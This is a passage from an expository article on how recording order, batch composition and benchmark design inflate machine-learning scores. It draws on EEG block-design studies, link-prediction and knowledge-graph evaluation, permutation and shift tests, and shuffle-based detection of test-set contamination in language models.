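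The correction draws the items for the negative pairs from the list of link ends, so that popular items appear as often in the negative pairs as in the real links. In the protein example, this lowers the hub rule's accuracy to about 50%. In the 90 networks, the degree baseline fell to 0.54 and ranked last, while a graph neural network called GCN rose from 14th to second. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026) found an even larger effect in links between dark-web sites. A degree-only score fell from 0.976 with random negatives to 0.665 with a similar correction, and to 0.550 when the negatives matched the real links more closely.

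Well-connected people do make more new contacts, so one could object that popularity is real information. Aiyappa and colleagues answer this best by comparing both benchmarks with a practical task, recommending 50 possible partners for each item. The corrected benchmark's ranking of the methods was closer to their ranking on that task than the original benchmark's was. Graph neural networks trained on the corrected pairs were also generally better at finding communities in artificial networks, so random negatives seem to distort training as well as testing.

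However, the correction hides any real effect of popularity, so it is the wrong test for someone who wants to know how many links an item will gain. In an incomplete network, unconnected pairs of popular items are also probably more likely to be real links that nobody has recorded, which would make them false negatives. Matching degrees doesn't remove every cue, because unconnected pairs also tend to be farther apart in the network.

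### The correct answer listed first

In ranking tests, the correct answer's position in the list of candidates can affect the score even if the model never uses that position. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) reports this for knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". The test hides one part of a fact, and the model scores every possible replacement. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank.

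Some evaluation programs put the correct answer at the top of the list before sorting, so it ranked above every candidate with the same score. A model that gave every candidate the same score would have a perfect MRR of 1. That model's MRR would be about 0.0007 if the correct answer were placed at random among 14,541 candidates.

Some neural networks often gave wrong answers exactly the same score as the right one. In one example, ConvKB did this for 8,520 wrong answers. It averaged 125 such ties per question and CapsE averaged 197, compared with 0.002 for an older network, ConvE. Sun and colleagues traced the ties to a step that turns negative numbers into zeros. This step zeroed 87% of the values in ConvKB and 92% in CapsE, which left many candidates with identical scores.

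They scored the same models with the correct answer first, in a random position, and last:

| Model | First | Random | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvKB | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

CapsE went from the best of the three to the worst. Another model, KBAT, fell from a published 0.518 to 0.157 for a different reason. The choice of negatives had leaked facts from the test set into its training.

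The evaluation program added the advantage after CapsE had produced its scores, so the model had not learned to exploit the list, but the published result was still misleading. Both ConvKB and CapsE had beaten ConvE by a wide margin on this dataset but did worse than ConvE on another, which was one warning sign.

Placing the correct answer at random among tied candidates fixes the problem with almost no downside. The results barely changed across five random seeds, and later work such as *MLMLM* (2020) adopted the rule. *A Comparative Study of Distributional and Symbolic Paradigms for Relational Learning* (2018), whose first results were too optimistic because of ties, instead averages the best and worst ranks the correct answer could have. The two methods can give slightly different scores. If the correct answer ties with one other candidate for first place, random placement gives an average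 reciprocal rank of 0.75, while the average rank of 1.5 gives 0.67.

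## How does the order of recording end up inside the data?

Suppose a photographer takes all the cat pictures in the morning and all the dog pictures in the afternoon. The shadows in each picture then reflect the *acquisition order*, the order in which someone recorded the data, so they still predict the label after shuffling. A classifier can learn to recognize the time of day instead of the animal.

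The best-documented cases come from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. These voltages drift over seconds and minutes as the skin, the electrode contacts and the person's alertness change. A simple model of the recording at time $t$ is

$$x_t = r(y_t) + d(t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $r(y_t)$ is the brain's response to a stimulus of class $y_t$, $d(t)$ is the drift and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. In a block design, with one class shown at a time, recordings from the same block have the same label and nearly the same drift. A classifier can match a test recording to training recordings with similar drift and copy their label, even if the brain responds to every class in the same way.

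### Forty kinds of object

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* that a neural network could tell from EEG which of 40 classes of object a person was looking at. Six people each viewed 2,000 photographs, 50 per class. All 50 pictures of a class appeared consecutively, for half a second each, with ten seconds of blank screen between classes. The network was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

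The training and test pictures came from the same blocks, with eight training pictures for every test picture and the rest used for validation. If the split was random within each block, about 96% of the test pictures appeared immediately before or after a training picture of the same class.

In 2020, Li, Johansen and colleagues argued in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments* that the network had learned the time of recording. They first showed that a classifier could reach high accuracy on the original data from a single millisecond of EEG, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so one random instant should reveal little about it, but the drift is about the same at every instant.

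They then recorded six new people looking at the same pictures, both in blocks and with the classes randomly mixed. *Confounds in the Data*, a follow-up by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues from the same laboratory, lists the results for each person. The table gives averages for two of the classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM, a standard method that doesn't use a neural network) and a small convolutional neural network (CNN). The filter in the last column removes slow waves by keeping only frequencies between 14 and 71 cycles per second (Hz).

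| Test | SVM, unfiltered | CNN, unfiltered | CNN, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class per block, test pictures from the same blocks | 100% | 89.1% | 53.4% |
| Classes intermixed | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Classes intermixed, but every picture labeled by its block | 100% | 98.8% | 53.3% |
| One class per block, tested on a second run in the same order | 21.1% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| One class per block, tested on a run in a different order (one person) | 3.0% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

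The third row is the most informative. Each block contained a random mixture of objects, so its label identified only when the person saw an object, not which object it was. The classifiers predicted these meaningless labels at least as well as they had predicted the real classes in the first row. With the filter, the CNN's averages in the two rows differ by only 0.1 points. The classifiers in the first row could therefore have scored just as well without any information about the objects, although this doesn't prove that they ignored them.

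The last two rows show a second cue. A separate run shares no blocks with the training data, but the SVM still scored 21% when both runs showed the classes in the same order. The drift apparently follows a roughly similar course in each run, so the time since the start of a run also helps predict the class. Testing on a second run is therefore not enough if the experimenter reuses the schedule.

Li and colleagues also ran the original network on the original data after applying a high-pass filter, which removes slow changes. The 2017 paper had described such filtering, but its authors confirmed by email that they had not applied it. The released code scored about 93% without the filter, but accuracy fell to between 29.7% and 32.4% with it, depending on the cutoff, so most of the original accuracy depended on slow changes in voltage. The remaining 30% is 12 times the chance level, but it isn't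 good evidence that the network recognized objects, because a classifier could predict meaningless block labels in the new recordings with 53% accuracy even after filtering.

The 2017 study also trained an image classifier to reproduce the EEG network's output, and presented the result as computer vision guided by the brain. Li and colleagues showed that this method needed only the class labels by replacing the brain data with random codes that were similar for pictures of the same class. On a different set of photographs, a classifier using features derived from these codes was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.9% for one using the original image features.

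### The original team's reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) accepted in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* that drift had inflated the 82.9%, but argued that the effect was small once they had filtered the data properly. Using only frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz, the original network scored 21.8% and a newer one, EEG-ChannelNet, scored 48.8%. They thought slow drift was unlikely to explain a result based on such fast activity.

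That argument doesn't account for slow changes in the strength of fast activity. A person who gradually tenses the jaw or forehead produces more high-frequency signal as the session goes on, and a filter that removes slow waves doesn't remove this trend. *How large an effect would we have seen?* (Adeika and Osuagwu, 2026) cites earlier research in which most scalp activity above 20 Hz disappeared when the muscles were paralyzed. Nobody has shown that muscle tension explains the 48.8%, but the choice of frequencies doesn't rule it out.

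Palazzo and colleagues' most direct test used EEG recorded during the blank screens between blocks. They reasoned that a network that relies on recording time should assign this EEG to the class shown just before or just after the blank screen. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, since two of the 40 classes count as correct. Four networks, each tested with two frequency ranges, scored between 3.8% and 9.1%.

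This is evidence against a very strong and simple clock in the filtered data. It is weaker evidence against the milder drift that could inflate a score, partly because six of the eight results were above 5%. Each blank period also lasts ten seconds, so much of it is several seconds from the nearest picture, whereas most test pictures were next to a training picture. The networks were not trained on blank periods, so they might have responded to them unpredictably. Running the same test on Li and colleagues' recordings, where the clock is known to be strong, would have shown whether the test can detect one.

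The reply also repeated the experiment with intermixed classes. With the true labels, all the networks performed at chance, as Li and colleagues had found. With block labels, they scored 5.1% to 11.4%, far below the 53% Li and colleagues got with filtered data. Palazzo and colleagues offered two explanations for the difference.

One objection was that Li and colleagues had trained a separate classifier for each person, while the original study pooled all six. Drift differs between people, so pooling might force a network to learn something more general. In one comparison, pooling raised EEG-ChannelNet's accuracy from 22.0% to 40.5% on the block design, but only from 8.9% to 15.8% on meaningless block labels. The two conditions were not equal, though, because the block-design recordings contained twice as many pictures per person.

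Pooling also doesn't prevent a network from learning each person's drift separately, because every person appears in both the training and the test data. Palazzo and colleagues themselves mention that EEG can identify individuals with 95–100% accuracy. When they added a strong time pattern to their data, pooling raised EEG-ChannelNet's accuracy on the block design from 80.3% to 91.6%. Pooling made two other networks less accurate, so its effect depends on the architecture.

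Their other explanation was fatigue. The original experiment let people rest after every ten classes, or about every six minutes including the blank screens. Li and colleagues' runs lasted over 23 minutes with no reported break. Bored people may stop attending to the pictures, which would weaken the brain's response and leave mainly drift. Palazzo and colleagues showed that accuracy above chance on data without class information rose from 4.4 points in the shortest sessions to 61.9 in the longest. But duration was not the only difference, because the shortest sessions were used for the blank-screen test and the others for the block-label test, and the two longest came from another laboratory.

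The fatigue objection limits what Li and colleagues' intermixed recordings can show. A score at chance might mean that EEG contains no usable information about the object, or that tired people watching two pictures a second produced too little of it. Palazzo and colleagues add that the brain may still be processing one picture when the next appears. Neither point validates the original result, which would still need a test in which a picture's class is not tied to when it was shown.

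### Held-out people and 40,000 pictures

Researchers cannot run such a test within one person on the original data, because each person saw each class in only one block. The only way to keep a test picture's block out of training is to hold out the whole person. Li and colleagues had done this with their own classifiers and found accuracy of about chance. In *Confounds in the Data*, Ahmed and colleagues repeated it with the newer networks that Palazzo and colleagues had used. EEG-ChannelNet scored 2.6%, and none of the eight classifiers exceeded 3.8%.

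This refutes the idea that pooling had taught the networks rules that apply to people in general. The original recordings could still contain information about the objects, since patterns that identify an object in one person's EEG may not carry over to another's.

*Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that gave real object information a better chance to appear. One man viewed 40,000 pictures, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, in ten sessions over about half a year. Every run contained ten pictures of each class in random order. Each picture appeared for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank, which reduces the overlap that Palazzo and colleagues had criticized. The runs still lasted about 20 minutes, but all 100 showed a clear response to the appearance of pictures, so he was evidently looking.

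The best of eight classifiers, EEGNet, was right 7.0% of the time. Two others scored about 5%, and the remaining five, including EEG-ChannelNet and the original network, were not significantly above chance. So the EEG contained some information about the objects, but these methods could extract very little of it, even with 20 times as many pictures per class as before.

The experiment also helps interpret the held-out-person test. Three classifiers scored between 4.0% and 5.3% with 12,000 pictures from this one man, and between 2.7% and 3.6% with the same number of intermixed pictures from six people, each held out in turn. Real information about objects therefore transferred poorly between people, so a held-out-person score near chance would be expected even if each person's recordings contained a little of this information.

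Ahmed and colleagues write that "the EEG signal encodes a clock" and call the task infeasible with the standard methods of the time. They tested eight classifiers from 2021 on one man's data, using only the first half-second of each response, so their result can't establish a lasting limit. But it does make it hard to accept 50% accuracy on a much smaller dataset without a test that separates class from time. The filtered result of Palazzo and colleagues might include some real recognition of objects, but their dataset can't show how much.

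### The problem persists

Block designs have legitimate uses. They produce a stronger average signal, which many experiments compare between conditions without training a classifier. Problems can arise when someone else reuses the data. Li and colleagues examined 122 papers that classified EEG and judged that about a third had problems like those in the 2017 study. Another third seemed sound, and the rest gave too little detail to tell. In about a dozen papers, the original experimenters had designed their blocks carefully, but later researchers introduced the problem by dividing the data differently.

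A similar error has produced very high scores in *auditory attention decoding*, where a system uses brain activity to work out which of several talkers a person is listening to. The listener usually attends to the same talker for a whole trial, which can last several minutes. Researchers cut each trial into short windows, and if they put windows from the same trial in both the training and test sets, the system can get the answer by recognizing the trial.

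Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *CoupleFlow*, measured the effect by evaluating two of their own earlier decoders in both ways, on five-second windows with everything else unchanged:

| Dataset | Decoder | Windows split within trials | Whole trials held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven | Flow | 86.4% | 55.9% |
| KU Leuven | Envelope | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| DTU | Flow | 83.6% | 56.2% |
| DTU | Envelope | 74.4% | 57.7% |
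| NJU | Flow | 86.0% | 54.5% |
| NJU | Envelope | 70.1% | 50.7% |

Splitting within trials added 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points to accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Alavi and Williamson could not align the NJU dataset's EEG with its audio at any time offset, so the decoders could not have been following the speech, yet one of them reached 86.0% on that dataset.

Part of the gain may come from overlap between windows rather than from drift. The windows overlapped by half, so some test windows contained some of the same EEG as training windows. But overlap can't explain the whole gain. Alavi and Williamson also ran three published classifiers that predict which side the attended talker is on, and tested them only on the last tenth of each trial. On one dataset, the classifiers still scored about 99% from one second of EEG. They scored between 41% and 47% when tested on trials with speech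 that was not in the training data.

That second test changed the speech as well as the trial, so familiar stories might have caused the difference. Alavi and Williamson checked this by holding out whole trials but letting the same stories appear in training. This changed accuracy by −0.3 to +2.0 points for four decoders on two datasets. At least for those decoders, familiar speech mattered far less than familiar trials.

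Handwriting research has the problem too. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to tell from EEG which letter a person is writing or imagining. In one block-design dataset, the classifier's mistakes were concentrated between neighbors in the alphabet, such as *f* and *g*. Those two letters require quite different hand movements, but they were recorded close together if the experimenters went through the alphabet in order. This evidence is indirect, since nobody relabeled or re-recorded the data, but a classifier that recognized hand movements should have confused letters with similar shapes.

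Ravishankar and colleagues warn that preprocessing can't reliably remove such a cue after the recording. They collected new data with four letters in mixed order, and their best model averaged 41.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Their schedule still has a minor weakness, because every set of four trials contained each letter once. Someone who knew the earlier letters could use the counting strategy described earlier to guess the next one correctly more than half the time. The best model received only one second of EEG per trial, though, which probably contained little trace of the previous letter.

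Adeika and Osuagwu found the same kind of confound in a public dataset in which people pronounced words, said them silently or visualized them. Their classifier distinguished silent speech from visualizing with 86.0% accuracy. They then noticed that each of the 30 sessions followed the same schedule, with 40 pronounced trials, then 80 silent ones, then 80 visualized ones. A rule based only on a trial's position in the session separates the last two conditions perfectly.

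They tried to limit the effect of time by comparing only the last few trials of one condition with the first few of the next. But the condition changed only at breaks between runs. Comparing trials on either side of a break where the condition stayed the same gave accuracies of 50% to 63%, so the break itself affected the data. After they allowed for this, the difference between silent speech and visualizing was significant for only one of the four window sizes they tried. The dataset may contain a real difference, but its recording schedule makes that very hard to establish.

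### Blood samples, patient numbers and whale calls

Laboratory instruments also drift. In 2002, Petricoin and colleagues reported that patterns of proteins in the blood could identify ovarian cancer almost perfectly. They used a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass and charge. The biostatistician Keith Baggerly and colleagues reanalyzed public data from this line of research and found that, in one later dataset, the laboratory had run most of the healthy samples before most of the cancer samples. A change in the instrument between the first and last days could therefore look like a sign of cancer. In another dataset, they could separate the cancer samples from the healthy ones using a part of the spectrum that should contain mainly instrument noise. The blood may still have contained real markers, but researchers could not use these data to distinguish them from the effects of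 processing.

The trace can also be in a column that looks harmless. In the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, entrants had to detect breast cancer from features of X-ray images. The winning team, from IBM, found that patthe patients' ID numbers helped predict cancer, probably because the organizers had combined records from several sources, each with its own range of ID numbers and its own proportion of cancer patients. Deleting the ID column would remove this cue, but images from different sources may also differ in ways that a classifier can detect.

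In a 2013 competition to detect right whale calls in short sound clips, the order of the clips helped predict which ones contained a call, probably because a whale that has just called is likely to call again. An ocean listening station that records continuously could legitimately use this pattern if it detected the earlier calls itself. A hospital could not use patient numbers this way, because a new patient's number would reflect the hospital's own filing system and not the mixture of sources in the competition's patient data.

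## How can one tell that a model relies on order or batch composition?

In the whale-call competition, a model that recognized the calls could have had the same score as one that relied on the order of the clips. Scoring both models again on reordered clips would tell them apart. Other cues need different tests, depending on how the information reaches the model.

### Matching the test to the route

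| Test | Route it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the test stream | Internal memory; weight updates during the test; the order of examples in a prompt | Traces of time in the inputs; knowledge of the class counts |
| Regroup the test batches | Layers that mix examples | Traces in the inputs; any pattern that the new batches share with the old ones |
| Predict one example at a time, with the memory cleared | Internal memory; layers that mix examples | Traces in the inputs |
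| Compare with a blind baseline | Internal memory; weight updates during the test | Any cue that the chosen baseline doesn't use |
| Predict the block or time from the inputs | Traces in the inputs | Whether the model uses those traces |
| Hold out whole blocks | Traces in the inputs | Cues that all blocks share, such as a schedule that repeats in every run |
| Retrain on a new order | Weight updates during training | Cues that every order contains; effects smaller than the usual variation between training runs |

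Reordering the examples is the easiest of these tests to run, but some models pass it no matter what they have learned. A feedforward classifier with frozen weights keeps no memory between examples, so it gives each example the same answer in any order. The classifiers that scored up to 100% on the EEG blocks would therefore pass, even if they got every answer by inferring the time of recording from the voltages.

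A fair comparison between the original and shuffled orders keeps each input with its label and starts the model from the same weights and an empty memory each time. If the model keeps learning during the test, shuffling also removes real changes in the data over time. Near-future accuracy avoids this by delaying the test examples instead of shuffling them.

A network with BatchNorm needs to be tested on random batches as well as single examples, because switching to population statistics can lower its score on single examples even if it doesn't rely on batch composition. Wu and Johnson included random batches when they checked Ioffe's result.

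To find out whether inputs carry traces of time, a researcher can train a second model to predict the session or block instead of the class. The researcher can also check whether a model of one session fits later sessions less well. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* measured drift in brain scans this way, correlating the quality of the fit with the number of sessions in between. Both methods show only that a cue is available. Relabeling the trials by block, as Li and colleagues did with EEG, also shows how high a score the cue alone can produce.

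Holding out whole blocks of data tests whether a model relies on traces of order or batch composition, but the score can also fall because the held-out blocks contain different material or come from a different person. Retraining the model to compare data orders takes several runs per order, since two runs can differ by chance.

### A stream of 1,000 items

Suppose a test stream contains 500 cats and 500 dogs in strict alternation, and each model is told the correct answer after every guess. An alternator always guesses the opposite of the last correct answer. A content learner classifies each picture separately and gets 900 right. A third model recognizes 800 of the pictures and uses the alternator's rule on the other 200.

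| Model | Alternating order | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Alternator | 100% | About 50% |
| Content learner | 90% | 90% |
| Mixture of the two | 100% | About 90% |

In a random order, the next picture belongs to the opposite class with probability 500/999, so the alternator's expected accuracy is barely above 50%. The standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so most shuffles give between 47% and 53%. The mixed model matches the alternator before shuffling and the content learner afterwards, so neither score alone distinguishes all three models. The drop in accuracy does, because it is 50 points for the alternator, 0 for the content learner and 10 for the mixed model.

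A *permutation test* measures how surprising the original score would be if order didn't matter. The researcher shuffles the stream $m$ times, runs the model on each shuffled version, and counts the number $b$ of shuffles with a score at least as high as the original. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

With 999 shuffles, the alternator's p-value is $(0+1)/(999+1) = 0.001$, because a random order essentially never alternates perfectly. The content learner scores 90% every time, so all 999 shuffles match its original score and its p-value is 1.

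The added ones count the original order, which is also a possible order. Leaving them out understates the p-value by about $1/m$ and can make it exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) criticizes many software packages for reporting p-values of zero. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact if the shuffles are effectively distinct from one another and from the original. Repeats are very unlikely with 1,000 items.

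The minimum p-value of 0.001 depends only on the number of shuffles. With 9,999 shuffles, the alternator's p-value would be 0.0001. This matters when someone tests many models. A researcher who tests 100 models and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm could require a p-value of at most 0.0005 for each, which 999 shuffles can't produce. A small p-value also doesn't mean a large effect, since the mixed model has the same p-value of 0.001 as the alternator.

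### When free shuffling gives the wrong answer

Free shuffling suits this example because it destroys the order, and the question is whether order matters. It doesn't suit the question of whether a model's outputs follow the labels at all. If a classifier's outputs drift slowly during an EEG recording and the labels come in long runs, the two can rise and fall together by chance. Shuffling the labels freely breaks up the runs, so the shuffled labels rarely line up with the drift, and the original match looks like stronger evidence than it is. The original score needs to be compared with a valid *null*, meaning a set of scores that could have occurred if outputs and labels were unrelated. Here, that requires labels that still come in runs.

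Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, simulated pairs of unrelated series, each with 300 binary labels. At every step, each series had a 10% chance of switching to a random state. A standard test that treats the records as independent usually found a relationship, because the labels form long runs. The correlation between labels $k$ steps apart within a series is $0.9^k$, which makes chance agreement between the two series vary about three times as much as it would without runs. The 300 records therefore provide about as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and a test that shuffles the labels freely would wrongly find a relationship in about half of the pairs at the 5% level.

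More data can make the problem worse. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) studies series in which every step adds to the last value, so they wander without returning to a fixed level. Distance correlation, which is zero only if two variables are independent, averaged 0.50 between unrelated walks of 5,000 steps, compared with 0.025 between the individual steps. Zhu and Xie proved that as such walks get longer, the probability that a test based on ordinary shuffling wrongly finds a relationship approaches 100%.

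One remedy is *block permutation*, which cuts the series into stretches of neighboring records and shuffles the stretches, preserving the correlations within each one. Adolf, Weston and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging*, re-analyzed 1,465 brain recordings of resting people as if they had alternated between 30 seconds of activity and 30 seconds of rest. Since no one had, any apparent response to this schedule was a false finding. An earlier analysis of nearly the same recordings, which used a simple model to correct for the correlation between scans, had produced at least one false finding in 27% to 34% of the recordings under comparable settings. Block permutation kept the rate at about the intended 5%.

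The blocks should be long enough for the correlation to fade. If neighboring records have a correlation of 0.4, and each further step multiplies it by 0.4, it is below 0.001 after ten steps. But longer blocks leave fewer arrangements to compare. Six blocks have only 720 possible orders, too few for a p-value of 0.001. Adolf and colleagues therefore move a random number of records from the start of the series to the end before cutting it, which creates more arrangements and keeps the cuts from always matching the experiment's schedule.

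A *circular shift* moves the whole label sequence along by a random amount and wraps the labels that run off the end back to the beginning. This keeps every run intact except at the join. Yao, Salamanca González and colleagues (2026) used this kind of null in *Eccentricity Confound in EEG-Based Visual Attention Decoding from Gaze-Fixated Neural Tracking* to test whether EEG responses followed the motion in videos, because it changes how the EEG and the motion line up but not the patterns within each.

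Circular shifts have two weaknesses, which Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, describe. They make the first and last records neighbors, and two shifts that differ by one step give nearly the same result, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. Yuan and Shou's test, which Harris had proposed independently, drops $r$ records from each end of one series and slides the other by up to $r$ steps either way, without wrapping. If $B$ of the $2r+1$ alignments, including the true one, match at least as well as the true one, the test statistic is

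$$u = \frac{B}{r+1}.$$

When the two series are unrelated, $u$ is at most 0.05 no more than 5% of the time, provided that one of them is *stationary*, meaning that its statistical behavior doesn't change over time. With $r = 19$, the true alignment has to beat all 38 others for $u$ to be that low. In Harris's simulations, this happened for 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and 869 of 1,000 related ones. Smaller values of $u$ require dropping more records, though. A value of 0.001 would require dropping 999 from each end, which is impossible with a stream of 1,000.

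Wrapping around can be acceptable in long series. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025) proved in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* that a slightly stricter version of the circular test keeps false alarms close to the chosen level if both series are stationary, their correlations fade quickly, and no short stretch has much influence on the result. Short recordings may not allow enough independent shifts. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* that 100 independent shifts of a speech loudness signal need at least 4.25 minutes of data. They prefer to compare the brain's response with real speech from another part of the recording, which also preserves natural variation between passages.

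No single null works for every schedule. Shifting an alternating label sequence by an even number of steps leaves it unchanged, so the alternator still scores 100%. Across all 999 shifts, its p-value is 0.5, so the test doesn't detect that it relies on order. Permuting whole blocks also fails for the 40-class EEG design. Each class has only one block, so exchanging the blocks' labels just renames the classes. A classifier retrained on the new labels should do just as well, and the p-value would be near 1.

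### Has a language model seen the test?

A preference for one order can also be evidence about a model's training data. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, which may include benchmarks later used to test the models. This is called *contamination*. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) detects it by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's published order than to shuffled versions.

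A language model assigns a probability to a text by predicting each word from the words before it. If it has memorized a file in which question 18 directly follows question 17, it can predict the opening of question 18 better after seeing question 17. Shuffling the questions removes that advantage. If the questions are exchangeable, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

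In the basic version, the tester joins the examples $X$ into one text, calculates its log-probability $\log p_\theta(X)$ under the model $\theta$, and repeats this for $m$ shuffles. The p-value has the same form as before, where $b$ is the number of shuffles more probable than the published order. If the file is exchangeable and the model hasn't seen it, the published order is equally likely to have any rank, so a threshold of 5% gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%. This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the model works.

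But a very small p-value would need a huge number of shuffles, and the published order would have to be more probable than almost all of them. Oren and colleagues therefore also cut the file into $r$ consecutive pieces, or shards. They shuffle the examples within each shard and calculate

$$s_i = \log p_\theta(S_i) - \text{mean}_\pi\,\log p_\theta(S_{i,\pi}),$$

where $S_i$ is shard $i$ in its published order and $S_{i,\pi}$ is a shuffled version. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average $s_i$ is above zero. This version can detect a small preference that recurs across shards. Its false-alarm rate is only approximately correct, and the proof assumes that examples are independent draws from the same distribution.

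To measure the test's power, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text with ten test sets inserted, most of them with about 1,000 examples. They first shuffled the examples within each set to make them exchangeable.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-value, basic version | p-value, sharded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
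| 10 | 3 | About 0.01 | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ or lower |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | About 0.01 | Too small to compute |

The basic version used 100 shuffles, so its p-value could not go below about 0.01. Matching the sharded test's p-value of $2 \times 10^{-11}$ would have taken about 50 billion shuffles. In a further experiment with one to seven copies of each file in the training data, the sharded test detected some files at two copies and became reliable at about four. It could not reliably detect a single copy, so a negative result doesn't show that a model was never trained on a benchmark.

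Oren and colleagues then tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 XL on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. With 31 comparisons, at least one result that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the researchers advise caution.

### Files that were never exchangeable

Real benchmark files often break the test's main assumption. If a file groups questions about the same passage, any language model may assign that order a higher probability because the passage repeats. Oren and colleagues ran their test on MMLU, which consists of 57 separate files. The test flagged 14 of them for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical texts. These were false positives, since neither model could have been trained on the questions.

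Interpreting a positive result requires such controls. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several models with about seven billion parameters and flagged all but one on multilingual benchmarks, at a threshold of 0.001. The flagged datasets included XQuAD, which has several questions per passage, so its order alone might explain the result.

A more recent audit shows how much the results depend on the controls. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) used 10,000 shuffles to test five open models from 2024 and 2025 that answer questions about images. The control was BLIP-2, a 2023 model with no known training on medical questions.

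On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002, but BLIP-2, a control, had 0.0016. Xu and colleagues concluded that the file's order caused the low values, probably because it groups questions by source slide. Their best evidence of contamination is for Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE-En, a set of radiology questions, with a p-value of 0.0005, or 0.0135 after correcting for 27 comparisons. On the same questions, BLIP-2 and a second control had p-values of 0.31 and 0.97, and InternVL3, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision had values between 0.44 and 0.87.

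On a public copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, the test flagged five models but not BLIP-2. Xu and colleagues consider this strong evidence of contamination, but two of their results cast doubt on it. BLIP-2's p-value was 1.000, so it assigned the published order a lower probability than practically every shuffle. An exchangeable file would produce a p-value that high about once in 2,000 tests. The five flagged models also assigned relatively high probability to a version sorted by answer length, although there is no reason to think they were trained on the file in that order. They may assign higher probability to orderly files whether or not they were trained on them.

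Xu and colleagues also sorted the questions by a hash, a scrambled code computed from each question's identifier, and the preference disappeared. This result doesn't show whether the preference came from memorization or from the grouping of questions, because a hash order is in effect another random shuffle, which should remove the preference in either case.

The test has other limits when applied to current models. It needs the probability the model assigns to a given text, so it can't be used on a service that returns only generated answers. It also detects only copies that keep the published order, so a model can learn the answers undetected if developers shuffle the questions before training or include paraphrases. And a positive result doesn't show that contamination raised the model's score, since remembering which question comes next is different from remembering its answer. Someone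 with access to the model's internals can instead look for traces of training order in its activations.

Benchmark creators can fix the main problem by shuffling their files before publication and stating that they did, as Oren and colleagues recommend. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes another contamination test, also notes that only randomization makes the comparison exactly fair. Near-duplicates remain a problem after shuffling. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) warns that counting them as separate evidence makes a test look more powerful than it is, and treats all items from one source as a single unit.

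## How should data be shuffled and batches composed?

Psychologists had to deal with this problem decades before machine learning researchers did, because an animal that alternates between left and right can appear to have learned to tell two pictures apart. In a typical experiment, an animal sees two pictures side by side and gets a reward for choosing the correct one, whose position changes from trial to trial. If coin tosses decide the position, an animal that alternates will choose correctly at least seven times in 17% of ten-trial sessions. Jadoul, Duengen and Ravignani (2023) explain in *PyGellermann* that researchers often treat 70% correct as proof of learning, though usually over several sessions in a row.

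### Trial orders for animals

Gellermann (1933), in *Chance orders of alternating stimuli in visual discrimination experiments*, published 44 sequences of ten trials that defeat the commonest habits. If A and B are the two positions, each sequence

- has five As and five Bs;
- has no more than three of the same letter in a row;
- has at least two of each letter in each half;
- switches between letters at most five times;
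- gives an animal about 50% if it alternates singly (ABAB) or doubly (AABB).

The sequence ABBBABAAAB fails the last rule, because an animal that answers ABABABABAB gets 80%.

Jadoul and colleagues wrote a program that generates such sequences for other lengths. They point out the paradox that every added rule makes the order more predictable. There are 252 ways to arrange five As and five Bs, and only 44 satisfy the rules. Even the limit on repeats alone makes the order more predictable. Suppose a coin flip decides each position, except that the same position can't occur four times in a row. Half of the runs then have length one, a quarter have length two and a quarter have length three, so the average is 1.75. The correct position therefore changes on 1/1.75, or 57%, of trials, and an animal that always switches away from the last correct position scores 57% instead of 50%.

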